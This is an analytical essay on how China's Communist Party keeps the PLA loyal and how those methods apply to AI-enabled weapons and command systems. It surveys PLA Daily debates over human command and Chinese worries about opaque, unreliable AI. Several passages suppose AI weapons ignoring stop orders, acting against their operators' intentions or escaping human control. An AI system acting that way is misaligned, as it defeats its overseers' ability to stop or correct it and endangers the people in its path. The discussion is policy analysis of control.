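# How authoritarian militaries think about controlling AI-enabled forces

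## How autocrats control human soldiers

Authoritarian governments stay in power partly because soldiers obey them. Several of these governments are now buying weapons and command systems that run on artificial intelligence (AI), and need those to obey them too. China is the main case. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belong to the Chinese Communist Party, not the Chinese state, and the Party has worked for almost a century on ways to keep them loyal. The Party designed these methods for people, using promotion, persuasion, supervision and punishment, and it is unclear how any of them would apply to a drone.

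### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs an army to fight foreign enemies and to put down revolts that the police can't contain. But an army strong enough to do that can also overthrow the ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma.

The historical record suggests that autocrats should fear their own generals more than foreign ones. Mattingly (2022), in *How the Party Commands the Gun*, cites research that attributes 35 per cent of the breakdowns of autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 to coups, in which one part of the elite overthrows another. The military, most often senior army officers, led or supported about 90 per cent of successful coups since 1949. Mass revolts caused another 25 per cent of the breakdowns, and foreign powers imposed a new regime in fewer than 5 per cent. However, autocrats who lose wars are more likely to lose office afterwards.

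Soldiers can also bring down a ruler by doing nothing. Police can handle a small protest, but suppressing a very large one usually takes troops who are willing to shoot. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the armed forces of Syria and Bahrain killed protesters to save their rulers. Egypt's army held back, and President Hosni Mubarak fell. In 1989, China's leaders sent the PLA against protesters in Beijing, and it obeyed. The political scientist Jack Paine, whose work Mattingly discusses, argues that a competent army is a particular risk because its officers may expect it to outlive the regime, which gives them less reason to fight for the current ruler.

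*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) disputes the view that a stronger army is a greater danger to the ruler. In its simple formal model, officers planning a coup consider that whoever seizes power also inherits any dangerous enemy the country faces. The harder that enemy is to beat, the less attractive the coup becomes, so a serious external threat can make an army more loyal. This argument seems to work better for coups than for refusals to shoot, because a soldier who stays in the barracks during a revolt does not take over the government or its wars.

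### Coup-proofing and what it costs

Coup-proofing means taking measures that make it harder for an army to overthrow its ruler. The most obvious measure is to appoint people the ruler trusts. According to research that Mattingly reviews, Kenyan presidents posted officers of their own ethnic group to the regions where the presidents planned to coerce opponents. Rulers also set up rival forces, such as republican guards, militias and secret police, so that no single commander controls all the armed forces. Iran keeps its Revolutionary Guards, who have their own ground, naval and air units, alongside a larger regular army, and a regular officer attempting a coup would have to contend with them.

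Autocrats also control soldiers through surveillance inside the ranks and through purges. After Xi Jinping became China's leader in 2012, investigators went after Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong, two generals who had recently retired from the top of the PLA. The Party also expelled more than 80 serving generals between 2012 and 2014, according to *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’* (Wirth, 2025).

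Such measures tend to make an army worse at fighting. A general chosen for loyalty may not be the best one available, and forces created to watch each other do not easily fight together. Quinlivan (1999) described how the heavily politicised armies of Iraq and Syria could not reach their potential as long as their leaders kept diverting resources to protecting the regime. Quinlivan also found that politics in these countries was surprisingly resilient in defeat. These measures can therefore make sense for a ruler, who may survive a war that the army loses.

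Incompetence sometimes helps make people loyal. According to another study that Mattingly cites, the officers who joined the secret police in autocratic Argentina were the least capable. Their poor career prospects elsewhere tied them to the regime.

Mattingly measured this trade-off between loyalty and competence in China, using data on more than 1,200 PLA officers and over 10,000 appointments. Loyalty is hard to observe in advance, so he used past work with a top leader as a proxy for it, and education, training and combat experience as proxies for competence. Chinese leaders generally promoted for both. But around two periods of domestic danger (the elite splits and protests of 1987 and 1989, and the fall of the politician Bo Xilai in 2012), the share of generals on the Party's Central Committee who had ties to a top leader rose from 21 to 39 per cent. After military incidents around Taiwan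 raised tensions with the United States in the late 1990s, the share with combat experience rose from 6 to 23 per cent, and personal ties counted for less.

Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reran the analysis on Mattingly's data and reproduced all the main results. These results still rest on a handful of episodes, and a shared posting is weak evidence of what an officer would do in a crisis. Rulers, like researchers, cannot see loyalty directly.

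Some scholars think a ruler can partly escape the trade-off by choosing methods of control that do not lower the quality of officers. Regimes that came to power through revolution also start with an advantage, because their armies often began as the ruling party's armed wing and developed alongside it. Coups against such regimes are rare. According to Mattingly, PLA leaders have never attempted one against Communist rule, although they have helped decide who wins power struggles inside the Party.

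### The Party commands the gun

The Chinese system dates from the first months of the Communist army. In September 1927, at Sanwan in Jiangxi province, Mao Zedong set up a Party branch inside a single company and recruited six new Party members. A company is small enough for everyone in it to know everyone else, so a Party branch at that level could reach individual soldiers and not just their generals. Xi has told the Sanwan story to troops himself, and China Information News (2026) printed it in April in a long feature by journalists from the state news agency Xinhua and the PLA's newspaper.

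Two years later, at Gutian, Mao had the officer corps swear loyalty to the Party. His resolution on the army's political faults blamed them on the soldiers' origins, since most were peasants or came from what Mao called the petty bourgeoisie. In his view, they had arrived with the wrong ideas, and the Party had to correct them before the army could do its job. *Reflections on 习近平* (2026), a blog essay on a speech by Xi, begins with the opening of this resolution. In November 1938 Mao gave the principle the form that Xi still uses: the Party commands the gun, and the gun must never command the Party.

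Xi has taken this history seriously. He held conferences on political work at Gutian in 2014 and in 2024 at Yan'an, where Mao consolidated his hold on the Party in the 1940s. Wirth reports that Xi repeatedly brings up the fall of the Soviet Communist Party, which he blames partly on an army that was not loyal enough.

Xi chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the PLA for the Party. A reform in 2017 cut it to seven members, and the purges of 2023 to 2026 removed most of the generals among them. Orders go from Xi through a joint operations centre to five regional theatre commands. Other CMC organs, responsible for political work, Party discipline, military justice and auditing, each monitor the officers in this chain of command.

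In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC) personally holds final authority over the military, under a rule known as the Chairman Responsibility System. Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* traces this system through Party and military documents. The rule has been in the state constitution since 1982, but the Party added it to its own charter only in 2017. The omission mattered because China formally has two military commissions with the same members, one of the Party and one of the state, and after a change of leadership the state's commission takes office four to six months after the Party's. In a crisis during those months, there could have been two chairmen, and officers could have chosen between them. Authority had already been split in another way from 2002 to 2004, when Jiang Zemin chaired the CMC while Hu Jintao led the Party. Under Xi Jinping's version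 of the doctrine, only one person can represent the Party's will to the army.

The CMC's work rules are not public, but a Chinese journal article that Snape cites gives a long list of what the chairman must approve, including troop operations, the appointment and removal of senior officers, spending on major projects, and the development of major weapons. A large AI weapons programme would therefore presumably need Xi's approval. He also signs every document that goes out in the commission's name, and a vice-chairman needs his permission to leave Beijing and inspect troops.

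A chairman who does not know what is happening can make little use of this kind of authority, so the system has three mechanisms for moving information. Subordinate bodies request instructions and report what they did, inspectors check whether those bodies complied, and "information services" verify and select what reaches the top. Snape points out that too many requests can create backlogs, and that outsiders may not know whether the mechanisms work as intended.

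*PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* (Saunders 2026) notes that many analysts also assume a tacit bargain in which the Party leaves the PLA some autonomy. The rules that Snape describes leave little room for such a bargain on paper.

### Two leaders for one unit

In the part of the system most foreign to Western armies, every unit of the PLA's ground forces from the company up has two leaders with equal authority, a commander and a political officer. *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), describes how they work together. The political officer is a military officer, not a civilian, and is called a political commissar in a brigade or larger formation and a political instructor in a battalion or company. The commander handles tactics and operations, while the political officer handles political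 education, morale, discipline and personnel files, and answers for the unit's loyalty to the Party.

When a brigade needs a plan, its staff write one and its Party committee reviews it. The commissar then approves it for the Party, and the commander gives the final approval. The commissar is the committee's secretary and the commander is its deputy secretary. The committee votes on major decisions, and both men have to accept the result. In an emergency either of them may decide alone, but the committee examines the decision afterwards.

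The political officer also watches the commander. His reports, which cover the commander's loyalty, go to the political officer at the next level up, through a chain that bypasses the commander. He and the committee must approve the promotions that the commander recommends. A commander who wanted to mutiny would thus have to win over or get rid of the political officer before word travelled up the other chain.

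T2COM was looking for weaknesses that American forces could exploit. Much of its evidence comes from Chinese manuals of the 1990s and 2000s, so some details may have changed. But the drawbacks it describes are plausible, since consensus takes time and the two leaders may quarrel. T2COM adds that the PLA is considering AI as a way to speed up its decisions.

Wirth finds similar problems in the PLA. Personnel spend 20 to 40 per cent of their working hours studying Xi's thought, depending on their position. PLA doctrine calls for mission command, in which a superior sets the goal and the officer on the spot decides how to reach it. But strict discipline and centralised power lead officers to pass decisions upwards. Chinese military writers have long complained of "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand orders from above, make a timely decision, deploy their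 troops properly or cope with surprises.

Political officers need watching too. They come from the PLA's own ranks and, in Wirth's view, see themselves more as soldiers than as Party overseers. They also appear especially prone to corruption. In July 2025 the CMC issued new rules for them but did not publish the text, so Tang (2025), in *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System*, inferred their likely content from 18 official articles. The first section demands loyalty to the Party centre, which Tang takes to mean Xi. Some model cases in the PLA's newspaper feature political officers who take over command posts, so the division of labour between commanders and political officers may be becoming less clear.

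### Who holds the weapon

All of these institutions deal with people, and the official language also focuses on people. On 7 March 2026 Xi told the PLA's delegates to the national legislature to make sure that modern weapons are "placed in the hands of politically committed personnel", according to Xinhua's English report, *Xi stresses enhancing political loyalty in military to advance defense modernization* (2026). The Chinese wording, in the second half of the April feature in China Information News (2026), is stronger. It calls for the weapons to be in the hands of "revolutionised" personnel, and one heading calls for the gun to stay always in the hands of people who are loyal to the Party and reliable. The feature also says that nobody who is of two minds about the Party may remain in the army, and it describes people as the core element of fighting power.

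On this view, whether a weapon is safe depends on who holds it, so the Party selects, teaches, watches and if necessary removes that person. Neither text covers autonomous weapons, and the slogan is not evidence that the Party has decided against them. But the slogan only makes sense if someone holds the gun. The holder of a fighter aircraft is its pilot. With a drone that picks its own targets, the holder could be the operator, the officer who launched it, the engineers who wrote its software or whoever has the access codes, and the slogan doesn't help decide which of them has to be loyal.

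### Intelligentized warfare and the human in the loop

The PLA expects AI-enabled machines to matter a great deal. It uses the term "intelligentized warfare" (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*) for war in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. Chinese writers see this as the latest stage of warfare. Mechanised warfare replaced human strength with machines. Informatized warfare, from the 1990s, linked those machines in networks, which gave the advantage to the side with better information. In intelligentized warfare, AI takes over functions that people used to perform.

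Xi called on the PLA in October 2017 to speed up the development of intelligentized warfare. For *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) read 52 articles published in Chinese outlets in the three years after the speech. They found that most of the writers did not define the term and that there was no consensus on its meaning. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government described intelligentized warfare as approaching. Wirth (2025) did not think the term had yet become an official formula.

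How much AI disrupts the Party's methods depends on what it leaves for people to do. Specialists distinguish three positions. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action, such as a strike. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own, but a person supervises it and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, no one approves the system's actions or supervises it.

Most of the writers Pollpeter and Kerrigan read wanted people to stay in command, especially of strategy, but many would give machines considerable freedom in combat. Two of them proposed that people choose the targets and assign the missions, and that the weapons then scout, strike and assess the damage on their own. The human's role in that scheme is hard to classify, because a person decides on the attack but doesn't approve each shot.

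Debates about keeping a human in the loop are largely about controllability, the technical property that a system does what its operators intend and that they can stop it. A ruler wants that, but also wants political control, the assurance that the armed forces obey the ruler and nobody else. If a general mutinies and sends an armed drone to attack the presidential palace, the drone may follow his route, identify the right building, wait for his approval before firing, and turn back immediately if he tells it to. It is controllable and has a human in the loop, but the ruler has no political control over it because its operator is the general.

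Control can also fail when a general is loyal. The general's drone might mistake a friendly convoy for an enemy one and ignore the order to stop.

"Machine loyalty" is useful shorthand for a system reliably obeying its intended master, as long as it doesn't imply feelings. Better engineering would help with a drone that ignores orders. It would help with a drone that obeys a mutinous general only if the engineers gave the ruler a way to overrule the general, and the ruler would then have to trust the engineers.

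## The PLA's claim that a human commander must decide

Writers in the PLA's own press usually say that in an AI-enabled force, AI may sort the data and draft the options, but a human commander makes the decision. Command authority, the right to make the final decision in an operation, comes with responsibility for the result, and these writers hold that only a person can bear that responsibility. Much of the evidence for their position comes from the PLA Daily (*Jiefangjun Bao*), the CMC's official newspaper, which regularly prints signed essays on military theory.

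### The argument from responsibility

On 31 December 2024 the PLA Daily published an article on AI and battlefield decisions. The article favoured a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*. Under this model, machines would analyse the data and suggest what to do, and commanders would choose the strategy and make the final decision.

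The article defended this arrangement on two grounds, ability and responsibility. It argued that AI lacks self-awareness, often lacks originality and works within limits set in advance by its algorithms, whereas a commander can react to events and exploit an enemy's weakness. A person can also guard against the errors of a "black box", a system whose inner workings nobody can follow. On responsibility, the article argued that AI cannot reflect on its actions or answer for them. It said that even autonomous missile defence typically leaves the final decision to human operators so that someone is accountable.

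The PLA Daily returned to the subject on 3 December 2026 with *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* ("How skill in command can meet the challenge of algorithms"). According to the article, algorithms are better at fast computation, recognising patterns and handling masses of information, while human wisdom consists in understanding complicated situations, seeing what a war is really about, judging values and bearing ultimate responsibility. It recommends responding to algorithms by reaffirming that this wisdom is irreplaceable.

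The argument from ability gets weaker as AI improves, and the views published in the PLA Daily have already changed. In 2024 the complaint was that AI lacked originality. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (November 2026), an essay on how AI changes the way armies understand a battle, Zhang and Meng expected a system to contradict the commander's intuition or propose a plan the commander had never considered, and they counted this as a benefit. The argument from responsibility does not depend on progress in the same way, because making a system more capable does not make it easier to hold accountable.

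But even if someone must answer for every act of war, that person could be the officer who sent the machine out, who could answer for the results without having approved each shot. The argument from responsibility therefore shows only that a human has to be accountable, which is compatible with a great deal of autonomy.

Chinese writers don't all hold the commander accountable in every case. Pollpeter and Kerrigan describe a scheme from Chen Cong's 2018 article on the law of military AI. If a system only supplies data, simulations and predictions, the commander answers for the result. If people and machines decide together, the people answer for human error. In air defence and other operations that need very quick decisions, people may not be involved at all, and Chen then holds the developer liable. The PLA Daily, by contrast, used air defence in 2024 to show that a human still decides.

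Other writers in the same survey said that programmers, arms dealers, purchasers, maintenance crews and even the weapons themselves might also be to blame. Some worried that spreading the blame so widely would make each person feel less guilty.

### People as the decisive factor

The claim about commanders also has an older source in Mao, who argued in 1938, when his army was short of modern weapons, that weapons matter in war but people decide its outcome. Many of the writers whom Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed seem to have applied this doctrine to AI, and some cited their Marxist and Maoist training directly. In their view, people remain the "decisive factor" however advanced the machines become.

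The survey is a reasonable guide to what the military press printed at the time. Of its 52 articles, 69 per cent came from the PLA Daily, and more than a quarter were by researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest research institute. Pollpeter and Kerrigan coded each article by theme. Cooperation between humans and machines was among the most common themes, appearing in 34 articles.

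The writers gave several reasons why people would stay decisive. They argued that somebody still has to invent, design, build and manage the machines, and that war is a conflict between people, fought to influence a human enemy. They also argued that machines can't match human creativity, so they may master the science of war but not its art. One researcher claimed that no intelligent machine could have imitated the flexible tactics that, by his account, repeatedly let the PLA beat stronger armies. Another listed "indestructible political beliefs" among the human strengths that can bring victory to the weaker side.

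Only the point about creativity implies a role for the commander during a battle. The other points could also hold for a fully autonomous army, since people would have designed and built it and it could still be fighting to influence a human enemy. Creativity is an ability, so progress in AI could undermine this part of the doctrine, just as it could undermine the complaint about originality.

The other side can also cite Marxist authority. The PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), an article of 24 October on trends in military AI, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that once armies put a technical advance to use, it changes the way they fight almost by force, and often against the will of their commanders. Three weeks earlier, the newspaper's *军规先于算法* (2026), or "military rules before algorithms", had a different emphasis. It argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only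 when armies also changed their organisation, tactics and methods of command.

The two principles are compatible, since a new weapon may force an army to change without determining how. But neither principle establishes whether an officer has to approve a drone's strike. The doctrine that people decide wars is too general for that, and an author takes no political risk by repeating it, so some of the repetition is probably ritual.

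### How often the newspaper makes the claim

The largest study of the claim is by Jaehwan Lim, who researches Chinese elite politics at Aoyama Gakuin University. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) started with more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. Lim then searched their full text for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or the responsibility for it, to a human commander and not a machine.

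The number of such articles rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose 2.6-fold over the same period, from 967 to 2,513. The share of these AI articles that included the claim therefore grew from about 4.7 per cent to about 6.1 per cent.

That change is modest, and part of it reflects a rise in the number of articles linking AI to command, which Lim reports roughly tripled. Among those articles, the claim became only slightly more common. For Lim's purposes, the claim's persistence matters more than its growth, because it shows that enthusiasm for AI did not displace the claim. An article from 2018 already described the human as the "leading factor" in war. One from 2025 argued that AI cannot settle who holds command authority, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war.

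Lim acknowledges that keyword counts measure how often the newspaper uses a particular framing and cannot replace a close reading of each article. Because "human-in-the-loop" is one of the phrases that can qualify an article, a description of another country's doctrine might be counted as an affirmation of the PLA's.

Some articles also support both sides. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite Li Minghai's January 2019 PLA Daily article among those arguing that machines cannot replace human ingenuity, but also for the prediction that deep neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, will take people "out of the loop". Li's evidence was the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's notes also cite Chai Shan's June 2019 PLA Daily article both for the view that people are the decisive factor and for the prediction that command systems will be so fast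 that they will replace people. A keyword search could well count either article as support for the claim that a human commander must decide.

This may explain why the two studies give somewhat different impressions. Lim found that whenever the newspaper's articles addressed who should hold command authority, they favored a human. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, drawing mostly on the same newspaper, found a minority of writers who expected machines to take over completely in time. Most of that minority seem to have been making a forecast about the speed of war, and a writer can forecast that people will lose control without recommending it. Lim also found almost no support in the PLA Daily for the substitution thesis, the claim that Xi wants AI to make up for officers he considers disloyal or incompetent. Likewise, none of the 52 articles in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's earlier survey proposed using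 AI to remedy officers' failings.

Lim also compared the language authors used to defend human command. Operational framings, which refer to the commander, the battlefield or the chain of command, outnumbered Party-control framings by well over 20 to one. This is surprising for an army that belongs to a political party. The authors hardly ever argued that commanders must decide because the Party chose them and watches them.

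Lim warns against treating the ratio as proof that the motive is professional, because professional responsibility and Party control are not separate in the PLA. An officer can defend the Party's interests with tactical arguments. Party control may also be such a basic assumption that nobody writing about command needs to argue for it.

A commander who can be held responsible is also politically useful to a ruler. The Party can demote, investigate or imprison an officer whose decision it dislikes, and other officers will notice, but it has no comparable hold over an algorithm. This is an inference from how the Party controls people, not the PLA Daily's usual case for human command. But it would give Xi a reason to approve of the newspaper's position even if he cared little about the philosophy of responsibility.

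### What the commander still decides

The writers whom Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed mostly wanted people to decide strategy, including when to start and stop fighting, but they disagreed about how closely people should control machines in combat. Two officers could therefore agree that the commander decides and still mean very different degrees of human control.

At the strict end, one article called for human control of autonomous weapons at every stage of the "OODA loop", the American strategist John Boyd's model in which a fighter repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts, trying to do so faster than the enemy. Another writer wanted commanders at all levels to make decisions and issue combat orders themselves. This writer thought that giving machines total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race".

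Other writers kept people in command but moved them far from the fighting. One imagined people working in "stealth" behind the scenes, mostly as commanders and staff officers. In another article, people set the goals and provide the software and data, and the AI carries out the mission. The 2024 formula, "humans plan and AI executes", would fit this too. The commander has tight control if planning includes choosing each target, but if it ends with an order to clear an area of enemy vehicles, the machine makes most of the decisions that kill people.

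Lim describes the PLA Daily's treatment of autonomy as a progression in which commanders delegate a bounded amount of autonomy and keep the authority to intervene. This would also let machines act without a commander approving each action, putting the human "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". The authority to intervene only helps if the commander notices a problem in time and can still communicate with the machine.

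The PLA Daily's *善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力* (autumn 2026) shows how broadly the idea of human command can be interpreted. It calls for "flexible command", with headquarters that can absorb damage, units that regroup easily and commanders who delegate authority as the situation changes. It also requires the PLA to uphold centralised and unified command, which is difficult to combine with this flexibility.

Zhang and Meng go further. In their division of labour, people judge quality and machines handle quantity, which leaves strategy, values and creative thinking to the commander. But they also describe soldiers, drones, reconnaissance platforms and command centres as "nodes" in a network, each with some capacity to think for itself. Without waiting for instructions, the nodes observe, assess threats and pass their conclusions to the rest of the network. If an enemy destroys a command post, the remaining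 nodes can together maintain a basic understanding of the battle.

This design is attractive militarily because an enemy could not paralyse the force by destroying its headquarters. Its appeal to a ruler is less clear. In the system Snape describes, authority runs up to one man, and a force that can carry on without its headquarters might also carry on without him. Zhang and Meng are writing about understanding a battle, not about permission to fire, so their essay does not commit them to machines that attack while out of contact. It does show that an author can reserve the highest judgements for the commander and still take away much of the commander's practical control.

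According to Zhang and Meng, AI extends an army's knowledge from what people can understand to what machines can compute, because algorithms find connections that people would hardly notice. A commander who approves a plan based on such a connection may have no way to check it. The PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) adds that AI has not removed uncertainty from command but hidden it in every link of the chain. A commander might therefore bear full responsibility on paper for a decision that the system in effect made.

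### The case for automating decisions

The main argument against insisting on a human decision is that people are slow. The PLA Daily (2021) reported that the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, about three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. By 2020, in Nagorno-Karabakh, drones found and struck targets almost simultaneously. These figures probably don't all measure the same thing, since a drone that attacks what it sees does less than the staff of an air campaign. But the trend is real enough to worry military planners, and the article concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience already looked dull and slow.

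In Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey, the writers who expected full autonomy reasoned that the battlefield would change faster than a human brain could follow, and that the roles would eventually reverse, with people supporting the decisions of machines.

Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads a PLA engineering university, made a related proposal in August 2026 in *China Military Science*, a leading Chinese military journal. Zhu wrote that the army should use algorithms to work out the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time, according to InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. In another article in the journal, researchers from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology made the more familiar argument that people and machines should decide together, with algorithms and big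 data helping commanders process information and develop their plans.

Zhu's proposal is the clearest departure from the PLA Daily's position, and his rank makes it hard to dismiss as a junior academic's speculation. But it may be narrower than it sounds, because "real-time decisions" could mean split-second choices, such as which interceptor to fire at which incoming missile. Many writers who defend the commander's role would let a machine make those choices. If Zhu meant decisions about whether to attack, the disagreement is fundamental. The second article shows that the journal had not adopted full automation as its position.

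General enthusiasm for AI is weaker evidence against the claim. The South China Morning Post reported that an April 2026 PLA Daily commentary on the war in Iran called AI a "core engine" reshaping warfare and described its rapid adoption as inevitable. But the priorities it set for the PLA mainly concerned battlefield awareness, for example early-warning systems that identify targets and track the enemy, and an army could use all of these while leaving every decision to its officers.

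A more serious challenge may come from authors who accept the commander's authority but question the value of the commander's experience. Zhang and Meng want military AI systems to draw on databases of past wars, exercises and other operations, so that any commander can consult what earlier ones learned. The art of command would then change from the sudden insight of a few geniuses into a resource that the system accumulates and improves. They write that superiority in understanding a battle now depends on who has the more advanced and adaptable system, and no longer on who has more experience.

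According to Lim, the newspaper has presented experienced commanders as indispensable since 2018. Zhang and Meng's essay appeared five months after Lim's data end, and a single essay is not enough to establish a trend. Still, it illustrates how the PLA could require a human to make every important decision and also believe that, with the right system, a fairly inexperienced person could do so.

### How far to trust an official newspaper

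Because the PLA Daily belongs to the CMC, it publishes nothing without authorisation. Lim therefore treats its articles as evidence of the PLA's institutional commitment to a position it has repeatedly approved and declined to revise, not of what individual officers think. Lim is equally cautious about silence, which may only mean that a subject is unprintable.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan add that articles in these outlets may not represent official policy. The two cautions are compatible, since the PLA can allow an idea to be published without ordering anyone to carry it out. The newspaper's contributors also contradict each other too often for every essay to be doctrine. A single article shows that a view is acceptable, but many authors have repeated the same view of the commander's authority for eight years, and it begins to look like a settled position.

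Chinese military authors also often express worries by summarising foreign scholars or discussing foreign armies. Some of the writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey who feared indiscriminate killing by machines used American drone strikes as their example. In spring 2026, Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* noted an increase in PLA commentary on the American use of AI in war. In March 2026, a defence ministry spokesman used the responsibility argument against the United States, warning in *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies erodes ethical restraint and responsibility in war. Such passages can criticise a rival, raise a problem at home safely, or do both, and the wording rarely makes clear which. An author who recommends a remedy for the PLA gives better evidence of concern about the PLA than one who only describes an American mistake.

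Self-interest is another reason for caution. Lim points out that defending the commander's prerogatives also protects the standing of professional officers against both algorithms and political actors. The argument that only a commander can bear responsibility for war is convenient for commanders, though that doesn't make it wrong. But officers and military researchers have careers to protect, and they would probably write the same articles whether they were worried about unaccountable machines or about their own jobs.

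Lim also suggests that if AI is replacing weakened commanders, Xi is imposing this on the PLA against its stated position. That is harder to establish because Xi chairs the commission that publishes the newspaper. He has removed most of the commission's other members, yet the newspaper has not changed its position on command. Perhaps the officers hold a view that he tolerates, but he may equally share it, or see no harm in a slogan that leaves him free to buy whatever systems he likes.

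Pollpeter and Kerrigan note that newspapers are not research publications and tend to give technical questions little space. RAND (2026) drew instead on more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-affiliated academic journals, along with public statements by senior officers. Journals give specialists more room for detail, and Zhu's proposal to automate decisions appeared in one. But they are still PLA publications, and an author would have trouble arguing in either a PLA newspaper or a PLA journal that officers were too disloyal to be left in command.

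## The machine failures Chinese military writers fear

Chinese military writers can criticise machines more freely than officers can be criticised. Their complaints range from shortages of training data to weapons that escape human control, and they propose remedies for many of these problems.

### Does the PLA overlook AI's weaknesses?

Some American experts have suggested that Chinese theorists overlook the vulnerabilities of AI and overestimate what it can do. Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, tested this claim in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* by reading all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the PLA Daily published in 2023. Of these, 132 dealt with military AI. Decision-making was the most common use discussed, with 40 articles, followed by unmanned weapons with 27.

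Chinese military writers warned, among other things, that AI weapons might act against their operators' intentions, that biased data could cause malfunctions, and that fast machines could start or widen a war nobody wanted. Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's dangers and limitations, and finds that its writers make much the same points as American ones.

According to Takagi, the PLA presses on because it expects AI to create new forms of war in which many of today's problems no longer matter. One argument in the newspaper drew an analogy with early twentieth-century London, where the manure from 300,000 horses seemed an insoluble problem until cars replaced the horses. The analogy works better for the problems of conventional war, which AI might remove, than for the problems of AI itself. Another argument was that ChatGPT had acquired surprising abilities once it had enough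 data and a large enough model, so it would be a mistake to judge military AI by its present weaknesses.

Takagi's review is good evidence that these writers know about the weaknesses, but it can't show whether the PLA's engineers have fixed them. Takagi counts the articles that discuss uses of AI but not those that discuss its dangers, so it is hard to tell how much of the newspaper's coverage dealt with the dangers.

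Earlier evidence points the same way. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of the 59, and defence industry researchers wrote 16. Many of the writers feared that using insufficiently trustworthy AI could start or escalate wars, kill civilians, lead to attacks on friendly forces, or make for less effective fighting.

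They also seemed worried that the PLA's technical standards and its methods for testing and evaluating equipment were not robust enough. This may be the most important complaint, because testing is how an army would find the other failures before a war.

Almost all of these articles predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they concern an older generation of AI. Criticising the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick treated recommendations as signs of weakness, assuming, for example, that an author who calls for better sensors thinks the present ones are poor. This is sensible, but it may overstate the problems, since researchers everywhere recommend more work in their own field.

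### Reasoning that nobody can check

A neural network is a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the outputs look right. It doesn't contain a list of reasons that an officer could read. Some of the 2023 articles in Takagi's review made this point and added that such systems rely on correlations without understanding the causes behind their conclusions. Suppose a system has learned that enemy units usually attack soon after their radios go quiet. It may predict an attack when the radios have broken down, and the commander may never learn what the prediction was based on.

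The PLA Daily's November 2026 article on command warned that AI can make a battlefield look transparent while hiding the uncertainty that remains. This is arguably worse than a known gap in information, because a commander who knows about the gap can at least be careful.

In an essay published later the same month, Zhang and Meng describe a process that could hide uncertainty in this way, although they present it as progress. Algorithms rate how reliable and recent each piece of information is and screen out whatever they classify as noise. The commander then gets a finished intelligence product instead of the raw data. If an algorithm discards an important report, nobody at headquarters will know it existed.

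Zhang and Meng also want commanders to stop searching for the best plan, because it keeps changing during a battle. The system would list possible plans with estimates of their costs and chances of success, and the commander would choose the most adaptable one. Giving probabilities is more honest than giving a single confident forecast. But a 70 per cent estimate is useful only if plans with that rating succeed about 70 per cent of the time, and few armies fight often enough to check this.

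The remedies in these articles mostly concern the commander. Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao's *辩证看待精确指挥* ("a dialectical view of precise command"), published in the PLA Daily in June 2026, warns that masses of information can create new kinds of fog, and that anyone who treats precision as absolute risks misjudging the situation and fighting rigidly. Zhu and Cai want commanders to practise making firm decisions on incomplete information. They also warn senior officers against using better technology to interfere in details and stifle their subordinates' initiative. This is reasonable advice for an army that insists on the commander's final authority, but it doesn't make the machine any less opaque.

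### Bad data and enemy deception

Much of machine learning depends on labelled data, such as thousands of photographs that someone has already marked "tank" or "lorry". Armies collect huge amounts of material from reconnaissance and intercepted messages, but according to the articles Takagi reviewed, it arrives without labels. It is also incomplete and full of anomalies, so a system that trains on it can learn the wrong lessons. Some writers therefore doubted that methods that worked for speech recognition or internet data would work as well in war.

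They had similar doubts about language models. They wrote that ChatGPT could give only random answers on military subjects missing from its training data, and could not update itself in real time. Part of this complaint is now out of date, because newer models can look up current information. But the most useful military data are secret, and a model without access to them will still have gaps.

Bresnick lists high-end sensors and the collection, management and analysis of data among the problems that may be especially relevant to the PLA. Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao (2026) propose a largely administrative remedy for the data problems in *把握军事智能体建设规律*, an August PLA Daily article on military AI agents. They call for a system to manage data from collection and labelling through to storage, sharing and security, and for high-quality datasets that cover many kinds of battlefield,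 target and situation. Such a system would organise the data better, but it could not make officers report truthfully when they are afraid to.

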